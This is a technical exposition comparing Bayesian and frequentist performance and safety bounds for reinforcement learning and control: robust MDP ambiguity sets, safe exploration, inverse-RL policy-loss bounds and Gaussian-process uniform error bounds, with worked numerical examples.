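Both regions give a valid lower bound for every policy and every possible assignment of values to states. The engineer needs much less, because the bound only has to hold for the deployed policy. It does if, at each state and for that policy's action, the worst case in the ambiguity set is no better than the true model when both are evaluated with the policy's own robust values $\hat v$.

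Petrik and Russell's method RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions") uses this weaker condition. For a given value function $v$, it finds the largest $g$ such that the true average $p^{\mathsf T}v$ is at least $g$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta/(SA)$. The ambiguity set then only needs to contain at least one distribution whose average is $g$ or less. It does not have to contain the true probabilities, or even most of the posterior.

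The ambiguity sets and $\hat v$ depend on each other, so RSVF computes them iteratively. It starts with one value function and builds the smallest $L_1$ ball that protects it. It then solves the robust MDP and checks whether the resulting value function is also protected. If not, it adds that function to the list of functions to protect and builds larger sets. Because this loop may never end, the algorithm can fall back on credible regions for the states and actions that still fail the check.

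The Bayesian approach has an advantage here because a posterior probability treats the data as fixed. A value function calculated from the data is then fixed too, and the bound only has to hold for that function. In a frequentist analysis the data are random, so the value function is too, and a bound for one function chosen in advance does not cover it. The frequentist has to use a bound that holds for every value function the data could have produced, or calculate the policy and its value function from one batch of flights and check them on another.

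In the one-step test, RSVF's estimates were too high about 5 percent of the time, which matches the permitted error rate, while those from Hoeffding and credible regions were never too high. RSVF's bounds were also the tightest of the three. However, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so the result shows only that RSVF is calibrated when the prior is right.

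Petrik and Russell also tested the methods on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent must swim against a current. With an uninformative prior, the credible region was only slightly better than the Hoeffding region, while RSVF was much better than both. None of the three overestimated the return, so even RSVF was more conservative than necessary. They suspect that the $L_1$ shape and the rectangular sets cause this excess conservatism.

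Informative priors helped the credible region more. In an inventory problem, the Bayesian methods used the fact that demand was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so they had to estimate only its mean. The credible region was then much tighter than the Hoeffding region, and RSVF was tighter still. The order was the same in a model of a growing animal population. Much of this gain comes from the model rather than from the prior over its parameters, since a frequentist who accepted the same normal distribution would also have to estimate only the mean. Petrik and Russell add that a suitable choice of prior can make the benefit of RSVF arbitrarily large or small.

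### A worked example

The one-step test is small enough that we can separate these causes by hand. An action leads to one of five next states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose 100 recorded transitions include 20 to each state, so the average value is 3. The bound has to hold for only one state-action pair, so it can use the whole 5 percent error allowance.

The Hoeffding region has a radius of $\sqrt{0.02\,\ln(2^5/0.05)}$, or 0.359. The worst distribution in the region moves probability from the state worth 5 to the state worth 1. Moving an amount $m$ uses $2m$ of the radius and lowers the average by $4m$, so the lower bound is $3 - 2\times 0.359 = 2.28$.

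If the bound has to hold only for these five values, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the average. The values have a range of 4, so the bound is $3 - 4\sqrt{\ln 20/200} = 3 - 4\times 0.122 = 2.51$.

A uniform Dirichlet prior acts like one extra observation of each state. The posterior for the average value is close to normal, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/106}$, or 0.137, so the bound is $3 - 1.645\times 0.137 = 2.77$. A frequentist who uses the normal approximation has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}/10$, or 0.141, and gets $3 - 1.645\times 0.141$, which is also 2.77.

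| Method | What the bound protects | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding region | All value functions | 2.28 |
| Hoeffding region, known ranking | All value functions with that ranking | 2.39 |
| Credible region, uniform prior | All value functions | just under 2.5 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | One value function | 2.51 |
| Normal approximation, frequentist | One value function | 2.77 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | One value function | 2.77 |

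The gap between the first and last rows is 0.49. Requiring the guarantee to hold for one value function instead of all of them accounts for 0.23, and replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a calculation that uses the observed spread accounts for 0.26. Switching from a frequentist to a Bayesian bound adds less than 0.01. The credible region, which is Bayesian but covers every value function, gives a slightly lower bound than Hoeffding's inequality applied to one function.

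The last two rows match closely only because the data are evenly spread. If all 100 transitions had led to the state worth 5, the normal approximation's interval would shrink to a single point, as it does for a clean flight record, and its lower bound would be 5. Hoeffding's inequality would give 4.51 and the uniform-prior posterior 4.81. The Clopper-Pearson bound is tighter than these two. It limits the combined probability of the other four states to 2.95 percent, and each transition to one of them loses at most 4, so the lower bound is $5 - 4\times 0.0295 = 4.88$. The Bayesian bound is looser than Clopper-Pearson here because the uniform prior counts as four imaginary visits to the worse states.

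### Intervals for individual transitions

Another way to build an ambiguity set is to give each transition probability its own interval. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) compare two kinds of interval in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, using a procedure that a user can stop at any time. The procedure alternates between collecting data and computing a robust policy. Like Meggendorfer and colleagues, they assume that the learner knows only which transitions are possible.

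The frequentist kind is the PAC interval, short for "probably approximately correct", which combines a Hoeffding margin with a union bound over all transitions.

The Bayesian kind is the linearly updating interval. It starts from a prior interval $[\underline p, \overline p]$ and a strength $n$, the number of observations that the prior counts for. If the learner takes an action $N$ times and a particular transition follows $k$ times, the new interval is

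$$\left[\frac{n\,\underline p + k}{n+N},\ \frac{n\,\overline p + k}{n+N}\right].$$

Each end of the interval is a weighted average of the prior and the observed frequency. The prior's strength is also a range, 5 to 10 in the main experiments. The rule uses the higher strength when the data agree with the prior intervals and the lower one when they do not, which gives conflicting data more weight. An interval can therefore grow as well as shrink.

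Suilen and colleagues tested these methods on six problems, including aircraft collision avoidance, a slippery grid, a chain of 30 states and a betting game. They repeated each experiment 100 times and started from prior intervals that covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. In every problem, linearly updating intervals produced an optimal policy first, although PAC intervals were about as fast on the chain and the grid. Linearly updating intervals also gave closer estimates of their policies' true performance. Both methods rarely overestimated performance, whereas simple point estimates often did.

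The comparison does not cleanly measure how much more conservative a frequentist guarantee is. The paper's formula for PAC intervals divides the margin by the number of transitions, but a union bound divides the permitted error probability instead. The formula also centres the intervals on estimates that include a prior. If the experiments used this formula, their PAC intervals were too narrow for a valid guarantee.

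Linearly updating intervals have a more basic limitation as certificates. Their width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With enough data, the interval becomes narrower than the error it should allow for. For a transition with a true probability of 10 percent, using the paper's wide prior interval and a strength of 10, the interval after one batch of 1,000 observations is about one percentage point wide and contains the true value in only about a third of repeated datasets. After one batch of 10,000 observations, it contains the true value in about 12 percent of datasets. The interval still converges to the true probability, but it usually misses it slightly.

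In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) describe interval learners outside the PAC family as "lacking formal inclusion guarantees", meaning that the intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true model. They still allow these learners for choosing a policy, because they produce tighter intervals from less data. They then certify the policy using PAC intervals on separate data. Errors in the first set of intervals may lead to a worse policy, but they cannot invalidate the certificate.

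In their problem, the environment is a further source of uncertainty because it varies, as when a drone flies in different weather each day. In most of their experiments, they learned a policy from 300 sampled environments and certified it on 300 others, with up to a million simulated runs in each. For a drone avoiding obstacles, the certificate guaranteed a success probability of at least 71.0 percent, and the true probability in the worst sampled environment was 71.1 percent. The certificate also guaranteed that the risk of a lower success probability in a new environment was at most 2.7 percent, and the measured risk was about 0.3 percent.

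Frequentist bounds on a policy's performance can thus be very tight without any prior when simulation takes little compute. However, Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson interval with continuity correction, and Budde and colleagues later found that its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels. Dividing a small permitted error among many transitions means that each interval needs such a high level.

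### Staying safe while learning

All these methods certify a policy after the data have been collected. A robot that learns by trial and error can also take dangerous actions early on, so some methods bound the risk during learning. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) takes a Bayesian approach, and *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) takes a frequentist one.

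Mitta and colleagues assume that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe but does not know where its actions will take it. The agent keeps a Dirichlet belief about the outcome of each action. From these beliefs it estimates the mean $\bar\varrho$ and variance $\bar V$ of the risk, defined as the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps if it then acts as safely as it can. It combines the two figures with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity with a given mean and variance can lie far above its mean. With confidence $C$, the risk is at most

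$$\Phi = \bar\varrho + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}.$$

The agent may take any action for which $\Phi$ is below a chosen limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

A Bayesian method can therefore be conservative for the same reason as a frequentist one. At 95 percent confidence, Cantelli's inequality adds 4.4 standard deviations to the mean, while a normal posterior would need only 1.6. The bound is still not a strict guarantee, because the agent only approximates the mean and variance. The required confidence $C$ also falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so eventually only the expected risk has to satisfy the limit.

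In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a narrow bridge on a grid of 400 cells. Each move had a 4 percent chance of slipping in another direction. Mitta and colleagues averaged the results over ten agents for each combination of prior and risk limit. The table shows the version with five actions.

| Method and prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Unsafe entries | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
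| Uniform prior | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Uniform prior | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Weakly informative prior | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate, confident prior | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate, confident prior | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

With the same 1 percent limit, the more accurate prior led to far more accidents than the weaker one. Mitta and colleagues explain that the accurate prior correctly put the chance of slipping in any one wrong direction at 1 percent, so the agent would walk beside unsafe cells. The weaker prior happened to overestimate that chance, at 6.25 percent, so the agent kept one cell further away and had fewer accidents.

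With the accurate prior, the agent also stayed within the limit, but it entered an unsafe state in about 3 percent of episodes. The limit applied to the risk over the next two steps, while the shortest crossing takes 22 steps, so small permitted risks could add up over an episode. An operator who cares about the risk over a whole crossing would have to set a stricter limit for each action, as in the run with a limit of 0.33 percent.

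With a uniform prior and the 1 percent limit, the agent often failed for a different reason. The prior gave it no information about what its actions would do, so near danger the estimated risk of every action was over the limit, and it chose one at random. If that action turned out well, the agent kept repeating it. In one run, it stood still in one cell until it slipped off.

Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, C-UCRL, instead assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or safety costs. A Mars rover, for example, might have an accurate model of its own motion but no map of hazardous ground. The constraint limits the long-run average cost. For each state and action, the algorithm adds a Hoeffding margin to the average observed cost, and it assumes the highest possible cost for any pair it has not tried. It then solves a linear program to find the policy with the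 highest optimistic estimate of reward that still satisfies the constraint under these inflated costs.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that the algorithm computes satisfies the constraint at every point during learning, whatever the true costs are. The guarantee requires a union bound over all states, actions, constraints, visit counts and times. The margin after $N$ visits at time $t$ is

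$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(SA(m+1)\pi^2t^3/3\delta\big)}{2N}},$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints. With three states, two actions, one constraint and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin at step 1,000 is 2.7 times as wide as an ordinary two-sided Hoeffding margin for a single average. Matching the ordinary margin would take about 7.4 times as many visits.

C-UCRL also needs a baseline policy that is safe from the start and tries every action in every state, and the algorithm returns to this policy regularly to collect more data. Choosing the policy takes prior knowledge, although that knowledge is not expressed as a probability distribution. In a simple test with two options, the best permitted policy chose the more rewarding but more costly option 75 percent of the time. The algorithm's average use of that option approached 75 percent without exceeding it.

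The experiments do not show which approach is safer, because Mitta and colleagues limit the risk of individual actions when the dynamics are unknown, while Zheng and Ratliff's C-UCRL limits an average cost when the dynamics are known. C-UCRL's guarantee would apply on the slippery bridge only if the agent already knew how often it slips.

### Bounds from demonstrations

Sometimes the engineer knows the dynamics but cannot write down the reward. A hospital robot that helps patients out of bed has to balance speed, comfort and safety, and a nurse may find it easier to demonstrate the task than to assign a weight to each. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from these demonstrations. The safety question is then how much worse the robot's policy might be than the best policy under the reward the nurse has in mind.

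Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference in expected return the policy loss. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as terrain type or whether a collision occurs, and that the absolute values of the weights add to one. Without the second assumption, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant would change the loss without changing which policy is best.

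Demonstrations never determine the weights completely, since many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Brown and Niekum therefore use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a posterior over reward functions. The likelihood is a softmax model of the demonstrator, who chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{c\,Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q(s,b)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $c$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At $c=0$ the demonstrator acts at random, while very large values imply almost perfect choices.

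The method then follows four steps:

1. Draw a large number of reward functions from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the possible weights in small random steps.
2. For each reward function, find the optimal policy and calculate how much return the robot's policy loses by comparison.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report a loss slightly above the desired quantile, to allow for the limited number of samples.

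The desired quantile is called the value at risk, a term from finance. The 0.95 value at risk is the loss that the policy stays at or below with 95 percent posterior probability. With 10,000 independent samples, a simple estimate is the 9,500th smallest loss, but the method reports the 9,536th as an upper bound with 95 percent confidence. This confidence level accounts only for sampling error. The 95 percent posterior probability still depends on all the posterior's assumptions about the demonstrator.

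### Demonstration counts and accuracy

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random navigation tasks, each on a 9-by-9 grid with eight types of terrain. They compared it with a frequentist bound that Syed and Schapire derived in 2008 from a Hoeffding-style argument about how often the demonstrator encounters each feature. The figures are average upper bounds on the policy loss minus the true loss.

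| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99 value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the upper bound was at least as high as the true loss. The Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match what the 0.95 value at risk achieves with one.

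The comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because the frequentist bounds are too large to be informative. Each cell's reward is one of the weights, so rewards on the grid differ by at most 1. With this experiment's discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10. A bound of 142.59 therefore adds nothing to what is known without data. By the same formula, bringing the bound down to 10 would take about 200 demonstrations.

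The two methods also use different information. The Hoeffding-style bound uses only the average features along the demonstrated paths, and it has to hold for every reward function. The Bayesian method uses each action separately. If the demonstrator turns away from a patch of red terrain, this is evidence, under the softmax model, against every reward function that would have favoured going straight on. A demonstration in this test contained 100 such choices. The likelihood therefore probably explains much of the gap, and a frequentist who accepted the same softmax model could use the same evidence. Brown and Niekum did not test such a method, so their figures do not show how much the prior contributes.

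In a driving simulation, the value-at-risk bound correctly ranked three policies after one demonstration of safe driving, with upper limits of 0.85 for a careful driver, 1.09 for one who ignored other cars and 2.44 for one who tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based only on average features ranked the careful driver last. That driver preferred the right-hand lane while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, and time spent in each lane outweighed the much rarer collisions.

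The accuracy figures are averages over random tasks, and they depend on two choices that suited the method. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior over the permitted weights and drew the true weights at random from the same set, so the prior apparently matched the tasks. They left other priors to future work.

The demonstrations in this test were also perfect, and the method assumed this by setting $c$ to 100. In a further test, the demonstrator took a random action 20 percent of the time. Values of $c$ above 1 and up to 10 still gave accurate bounds that were tighter than the worst-case bound. With $c=50$, the bound was often below the true loss. At that setting, the softmax model makes an action about 150 times less likely than the best action if its expected return is 0.1 lower. The method therefore treats a random action as strong evidence that the demonstrator preferred it. Increasing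 $c$ always made the bounds tighter, so tightness did not show that a bound was better, and the procedure provides no way to determine the right value for a particular demonstrator.

Brown and Niekum suggest that a robot could use the bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations, and later work has turned this idea into a test of whether the demonstrations suffice. If the hospital could accept a loss of 0.2 and its task resembled the grid problems, five demonstrations would usually be too few and nine enough. The robot can recalculate a credible bound after every demonstration without correcting for the repeated checks, because the posterior depends on the data and not on why the robot stopped. A frequentist bound would need that correction. But the Bayesian bound can go without it only on average over the prior, and a robot with the wrong prior or the wrong $c$ may stop at the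 first bound that is mistakenly low.

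## Bounding an unknown safety function with Gaussian processes

A robot that learns by trial and error often has to choose from a continuous range of settings. Suppose an engineer is tuning one gain in the drone's controller, which sets how sharply the drone corrects position errors. Let $f(x)$ be the drone's clearance from the nearest obstacle on a standard flight with gain $x$, measured relative to a typical value. The engineer may test only gains whose clearance is above a threshold $h$, but knows $f$ only through noisy measurements from earlier flights. The certificate is a lower bound on the whole function, and it determines which gains the engineer may try next.

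### Gaussian process regression

Such a bound is possible only if flights at one gain give information about other gains. A Gaussian process (GP) provides this link through a probability distribution over functions, in which the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A kernel $k(x,x')$ sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. With the squared-exponential kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2}$, the prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere. Clearances at two gains 0.1 apart are almost the same, while those at two gains 2 apart are almost unrelated.

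After $t$ measurements, the posterior for $f(x)$ is normal at every input, with mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\mathsf T}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$
$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\mathsf T}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}_t$ contains the measurements, $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ contains the covariances between $x$ and the measured inputs, and $K_t$ contains the covariances among the measured inputs. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

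For example, suppose a flight at gain 0 gives a clearance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so $\lambda = 0.01$. The posterior at gain 0 has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.10. At gain 0.5, the mean is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.63. At gain 2, the posterior has almost returned to the prior, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1.00.

A frequentist can use the same formulas without believing the prior. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) explains that the posterior mean also solves an optimisation problem that involves no probability. It is the function that best balances closeness to the data against a penalty for size and roughness. Bayesians and frequentists therefore usually start from the same estimate $\mu_t$ and the same $\sigma_t$, but differ over how far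 the true function can lie from $\mu_t$.

### A band that holds at every input

For a single gain, a band of 2.58 posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean contains the true value with 99 percent posterior probability. But a safe learner checks the lower edge of the band against the threshold at every candidate gain, and treats those that pass as safe to fly. If 1,000 candidates were unrelated and each band had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about ten bands would be wrong. The learner is also more likely to fly a gain if its band is too high, because that error can make an unsafe gain pass. It recomputes the band after every flight, so an error at any step can cause a crash.

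The learner therefore needs a scaling factor $\beta_t$ for which

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The frequentist again treats $f$ as fixed, and the Bayesian treats it as random. Fiedler and colleagues observe that all the common frequentist bounds have this form, and the Bayesian ones are very similar.

The value of $\beta_t$ determines how much the learner may explore. Suppose the threshold is $-3$. At gain 0.5 in the example, the lower edge is $-2.3$ if $\beta_t$ is 4.8 and $-5.5$ if it is 10. The drone may try this gain under the smaller value but not the larger one, even though the data and the estimate are the same in both cases.

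### The frequentist scaling factor

A frequentist bound has to rule out functions that pass through all the data and then plunge between two measurements. Most do so with an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm. Each kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps and the limits of such sums. For $f = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)$, the norm is

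$$\lVert f\rVert_k = \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)}.$$

With the squared-exponential kernel above, a single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10, and no function with that norm can exceed 10 anywhere. Rapid change also raises the norm. A function that falls from $+1$ to $-1$ over a distance of 1 needs a norm of at least 1.8, and one that makes the same fall over a distance of 0.1 needs at least 14.2.

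Suppose the engineer knows that $\lVert f\rVert_k \le B$. The measurement noise also has to be sub-Gaussian with parameter $R$, which means that, given the past, its average is zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. A result in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis then gives

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big) + 2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

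This factor holds at every input and step, even if the learner chooses each input based on earlier measurements. Here $\lambda$ is the noise variance the engineer enters in the GP formulas, and it need not equal $R^2$.

The log-determinant measures how much the learner could find out about the function from the chosen inputs, and later work uses a prior to derive it. It grows slowly when the learner repeats a measurement and quickly when it explores. With $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the log-determinant is 9.2 after 100 measurements at one input, and the noise term adds 4.3 to $B$. If the 100 inputs are so far apart that the kernel value between any two is essentially zero, the log-determinant is 462 and the noise term adds 21.7.

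Chowdhury and Gopalan's factor from 2017, which most analyses of safe exploration use, is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

The maximum information gain $\gamma_{t-1}$ is half the largest log-determinant that any choice of $t-1$ inputs could produce. It is hard to compute and makes the bound looser, since it assumes the most informative inputs whatever the learner has measured. In 2021 Fiedler and two colleagues replaced it with a log-determinant for the inputs actually measured:

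$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(\frac{\bar\lambda}{\lambda}K_t+\bar\lambda I\Big)+2\ln\frac1\delta},\qquad \bar\lambda = \max\{1,\lambda\}.$$

For $\lambda \le 1$ this is the same as Abbasi-Yadkori's formula, and for larger values it is slightly looser. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the thesis contained the better result several years before Chowdhury and Gopalan's paper, but machine learning researchers seldom used it.

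None of these formulas tells the engineer what $B$ is. Many applications simply guess it, or guess $\beta_t$ itself, which invalidates the guarantee.

### The Bayesian scaling factor

A Bayesian assumes that $f$ is a draw from the GP prior and that the noise is normal with known variance. Given the data, the error $f(x)-\mu_t(x)$ then has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$. The chance that it exceeds $\beta$ standard deviations in either direction is at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. For a grid of $M$ inputs, a union bound multiplies this chance by $M$. Setting the product equal to $\delta$ gives the factor that Srinivas and colleagues introduced for finite sets of inputs:

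$$\beta = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{M}{\delta}}.$$

This formula contains no norm, and the data affect the width of the band only through $\sigma_t(x)$. The formula holds at one fixed time, so to cover every step, the Bayesian has to divide the permitted error among the steps, for example by replacing $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ at step $t$.

A grid leaves gaps, and the drone's gain can take any value in a range. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, extend the Bayesian bound to all inputs. They imagine a grid fine enough that every input lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, and add an allowance for how much things can change over that distance:

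$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \sqrt{2\ln\frac{M(\tau)}{\delta}}\;\sigma_t(x) + \gamma(\tau),$$
$$\gamma(\tau) = (L_\mu+L_f)\,\tau + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{M(\tau)}{\delta}}\;\omega_\sigma(\tau).$$

$M(\tau)$ is the number of grid points, which is at most $(1+r/\tau)^d$ for a $d$-dimensional cube with edge length $r$. The Lipschitz constants $L_\mu$ and $L_f$ limit the slopes of the posterior mean and the unknown function, and $\omega_\sigma(\tau)$ limits how much the posterior standard deviation can change over a distance $\tau$. The engineer can compute $L_\mu$ and $\omega_\sigma$ from the kernel and the data. $L_f$ may come from a physical model of the system or from the GP prior, but deriving it from the prior uses part of the permitted error.

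The allowance can be large unless the grid is very fine. Suppose the gain ranges over an interval of length 1, the engineer has made 100 measurements, and the kernel and noise are as before. With $\tau = 0.001$, the grid has 1,001 points and $\beta$ is 4.8, but the term with $\omega_\sigma$ can reach about 20, which makes the bound useless. With $\tau = 10^{-9}$, that term falls to about 0.03, while $\beta$ rises only to 7.1 because it depends on the number of grid points only through a logarithm. Covering a continuous range therefore makes the Bayesian bound more conservative too, but only moderately.

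### A norm of 10 and a grid of 1,000 points

Now suppose the engineer considers 1,000 gains, accepts a 1 percent error at a fixed time, and knows that the norm of $f$ is at most 10. The Bayesian factor is

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1000/0.01)} = \sqrt{23.03} = 4.80.$$

The frequentist factor is above 10 before the noise term is added. It is 14.3 with 100 measurements at one input and 31.7 with measurements at 100 unrelated inputs. The Bayesian factor would reach 10 only on a grid of about $5\times10^{19}$ points.

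The difference shrinks if the Bayesian bound has to hold at every step, as Abbasi-Yadkori's does, because the Bayesian factor at step 100 then rises from 4.8 to 6.5. But the union bound over the grid is slightly loose, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. Using exact normal probabilities instead of $e^{-\beta^2/2}$ reduces the fixed-time factor from 4.8 to 4.4, and the true factor is lower still because neighbouring gains are strongly correlated.

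Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumptions. A norm bound of 10 allows clearances up to 10 units from the typical value, while under the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1, deviations beyond 5 are extremely unlikely. Suppose the true function has a dip of depth 8 at a gain far from any measurement. Its norm is 8, so the frequentist guarantee applies and the band has to include the dip. The Bayesian band reaches only 4.8 below zero there, so it misses the dip in every repeated dataset. This is consistent with the Bayesian guarantee because a value 8 standard deviations from zero has a prior probability of about one in $10^{15}$.

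The size of the gap therefore depends on $B$. With a norm of at most 1, the frequentist factor after 100 measurements at one input would be 5.3, close to the Bayesian one. But the engineer would then be assuming that $f$ is never more than one prior standard deviation from zero, which is a stronger assumption than the prior.

### Why neither guarantee implies the other

A frequentist bound that holds for every function in its class need not hold for functions drawn from the GP prior when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential kernel. Those functions lie outside the RKHS with probability one. Scampicchio and colleagues call this Driscoll's zero-one law, and note that the posterior mean always lies inside the RKHS.

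We can see why by drawing a random function from the prior and looking only at its values at $M$ grid points. The squared norm of the smallest-norm function through those values follows a chi-squared distribution with $M$ degrees of freedom, so its average is $M$. For 1,000 points, the norm is typically about 32. As the grid becomes finer, the norm grows without limit, so the full function has no finite norm.

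If the prior is right, the frequentist's assumption that the norm is at most 10 is therefore almost certainly false. Even on the 1,000-point grid, a draw from the prior satisfies it with probability below one in $10^{300}$. The frequentist would have to raise $B$ to about 33 to cover 99 percent of draws on this grid, and no finite $B$ is large enough on a continuous range.

The Bayesian guarantee does not imply the frequentist one either. The prior gives the RKHS as a whole probability zero, so a band could fail for every function in it and still hold for 99 percent of draws from the prior. The function with a dip of depth 8 is one example of such a failure.

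Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) argue in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application* that the Bayesian assumption is the weaker and more practical of the two. The RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. The Bayesian prior, by contrast, gives some probability to the neighbourhood of every continuous function. An engineer may also find it hard to choose a value for $B$, even for a known function, because the norm mixes height and roughness and changes with the kernel's settings. It is easier to say how high or steep a function is likely to be, and Lederer and colleagues show how to restrict the kernel's settings to match such knowledge.

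The practical point about $B$ is convincing, but the larger space does not make the certificate hold more widely. A prior can give some probability to the neighbourhood of every continuous function and still make the dangerous functions so unlikely that a 99 percent guarantee can hold without covering them. Assuming that $f$ is drawn from the prior means specifying how likely every kind of function is, which is a strong assumption about a real machine. Poorly chosen kernel settings led to violations of the bound in the same paper's simulations.

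### Separating missing data from noise

Abbasi-Yadkori's formula is also loose for a reason unrelated to these assumptions. It multiplies the norm by $\sigma_t(x)$ everywhere, but $\sigma_t(x)$ combines uncertainty from missing data with uncertainty from measurement noise. Far from the data, the function could take many values. Where data are plentiful, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from noise, so a large norm should hardly matter.

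Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, treat the two kinds separately. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights

$$\mathbf{w}_t(x) = (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

The error at $x$ is at most the error that the same weights would produce with noiseless measurements, plus the weighted sum of the noise. The norm limits only the noiseless part. For sub-Gaussian noise on a grid of $M$ points at a fixed time, the approach gives

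$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le B\,\tilde\sigma_t(x) + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}}\;R\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_t(x)\rVert_2,$$
$$\tilde\sigma_t^2(x) = \sigma_t^2(x) - \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}_t(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term closely resembles the Bayesian formula, with a union bound over the grid. For a continuous range, Teutsch and colleagues adapt the imaginary grid of Lederer's 2019 paper and add a similar allowance for the gaps between grid points. Earlier frequentist bounds avoid the grid by using an inequality that separates the noise from the weights. These bounds hold for all inputs at once, but they have to allow for a worst-case match between the noise and the weights.

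The table applies the three bounds to the example with a norm of at most 10, a grid of 1,000 gains and a 1 percent error at a fixed time. The engineer has measured one gain 100 times.

| Bound | Half-width at the measured gain | Half-width far from any measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori, frequentist | 0.143 | 14.3 |
| Teutsch and colleagues, frequentist | 0.050 | 10.0 |
| Bayesian, finite grid | 0.048 | 4.8 |

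Separating the two kinds of uncertainty removes almost the whole gap at the measured gain. The posterior standard deviation there is 0.01, but the noiseless part $\tilde\sigma_t$ is only 0.0001, so a norm of 10 adds 0.001 to the band instead of 0.1. If the last two bounds had to hold at every step, as the first does, their half-widths at step 100 would be 0.067 and 0.065.

Far from the data, the frequentist band remains about twice as wide as the Bayesian one. Abbasi-Yadkori's band is wider than the limit of 10 that follows from the norm alone. The new bound equals this limit and could be narrower there only under a stronger assumption, because a function with a norm of 10 could have a bump of that height in the unexplored region.

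Teutsch and colleagues compared the frequentist bounds in simulations with up to 1,000 measurements at randomly chosen inputs, a norm limit of 5 and an error probability of 0.1 percent. Their bound gave a smaller total uncertainty region than Abbasi-Yadkori's at all three noise levels and in one, two and three dimensions. The advantage grew with the dimension because more of the space was unexplored. Fiedler and two colleagues proposed another bound in 2021 that also uses the weights. It was up to 7.5 percent tighter with few data, but its scaling factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so it soon became looser as data were added.

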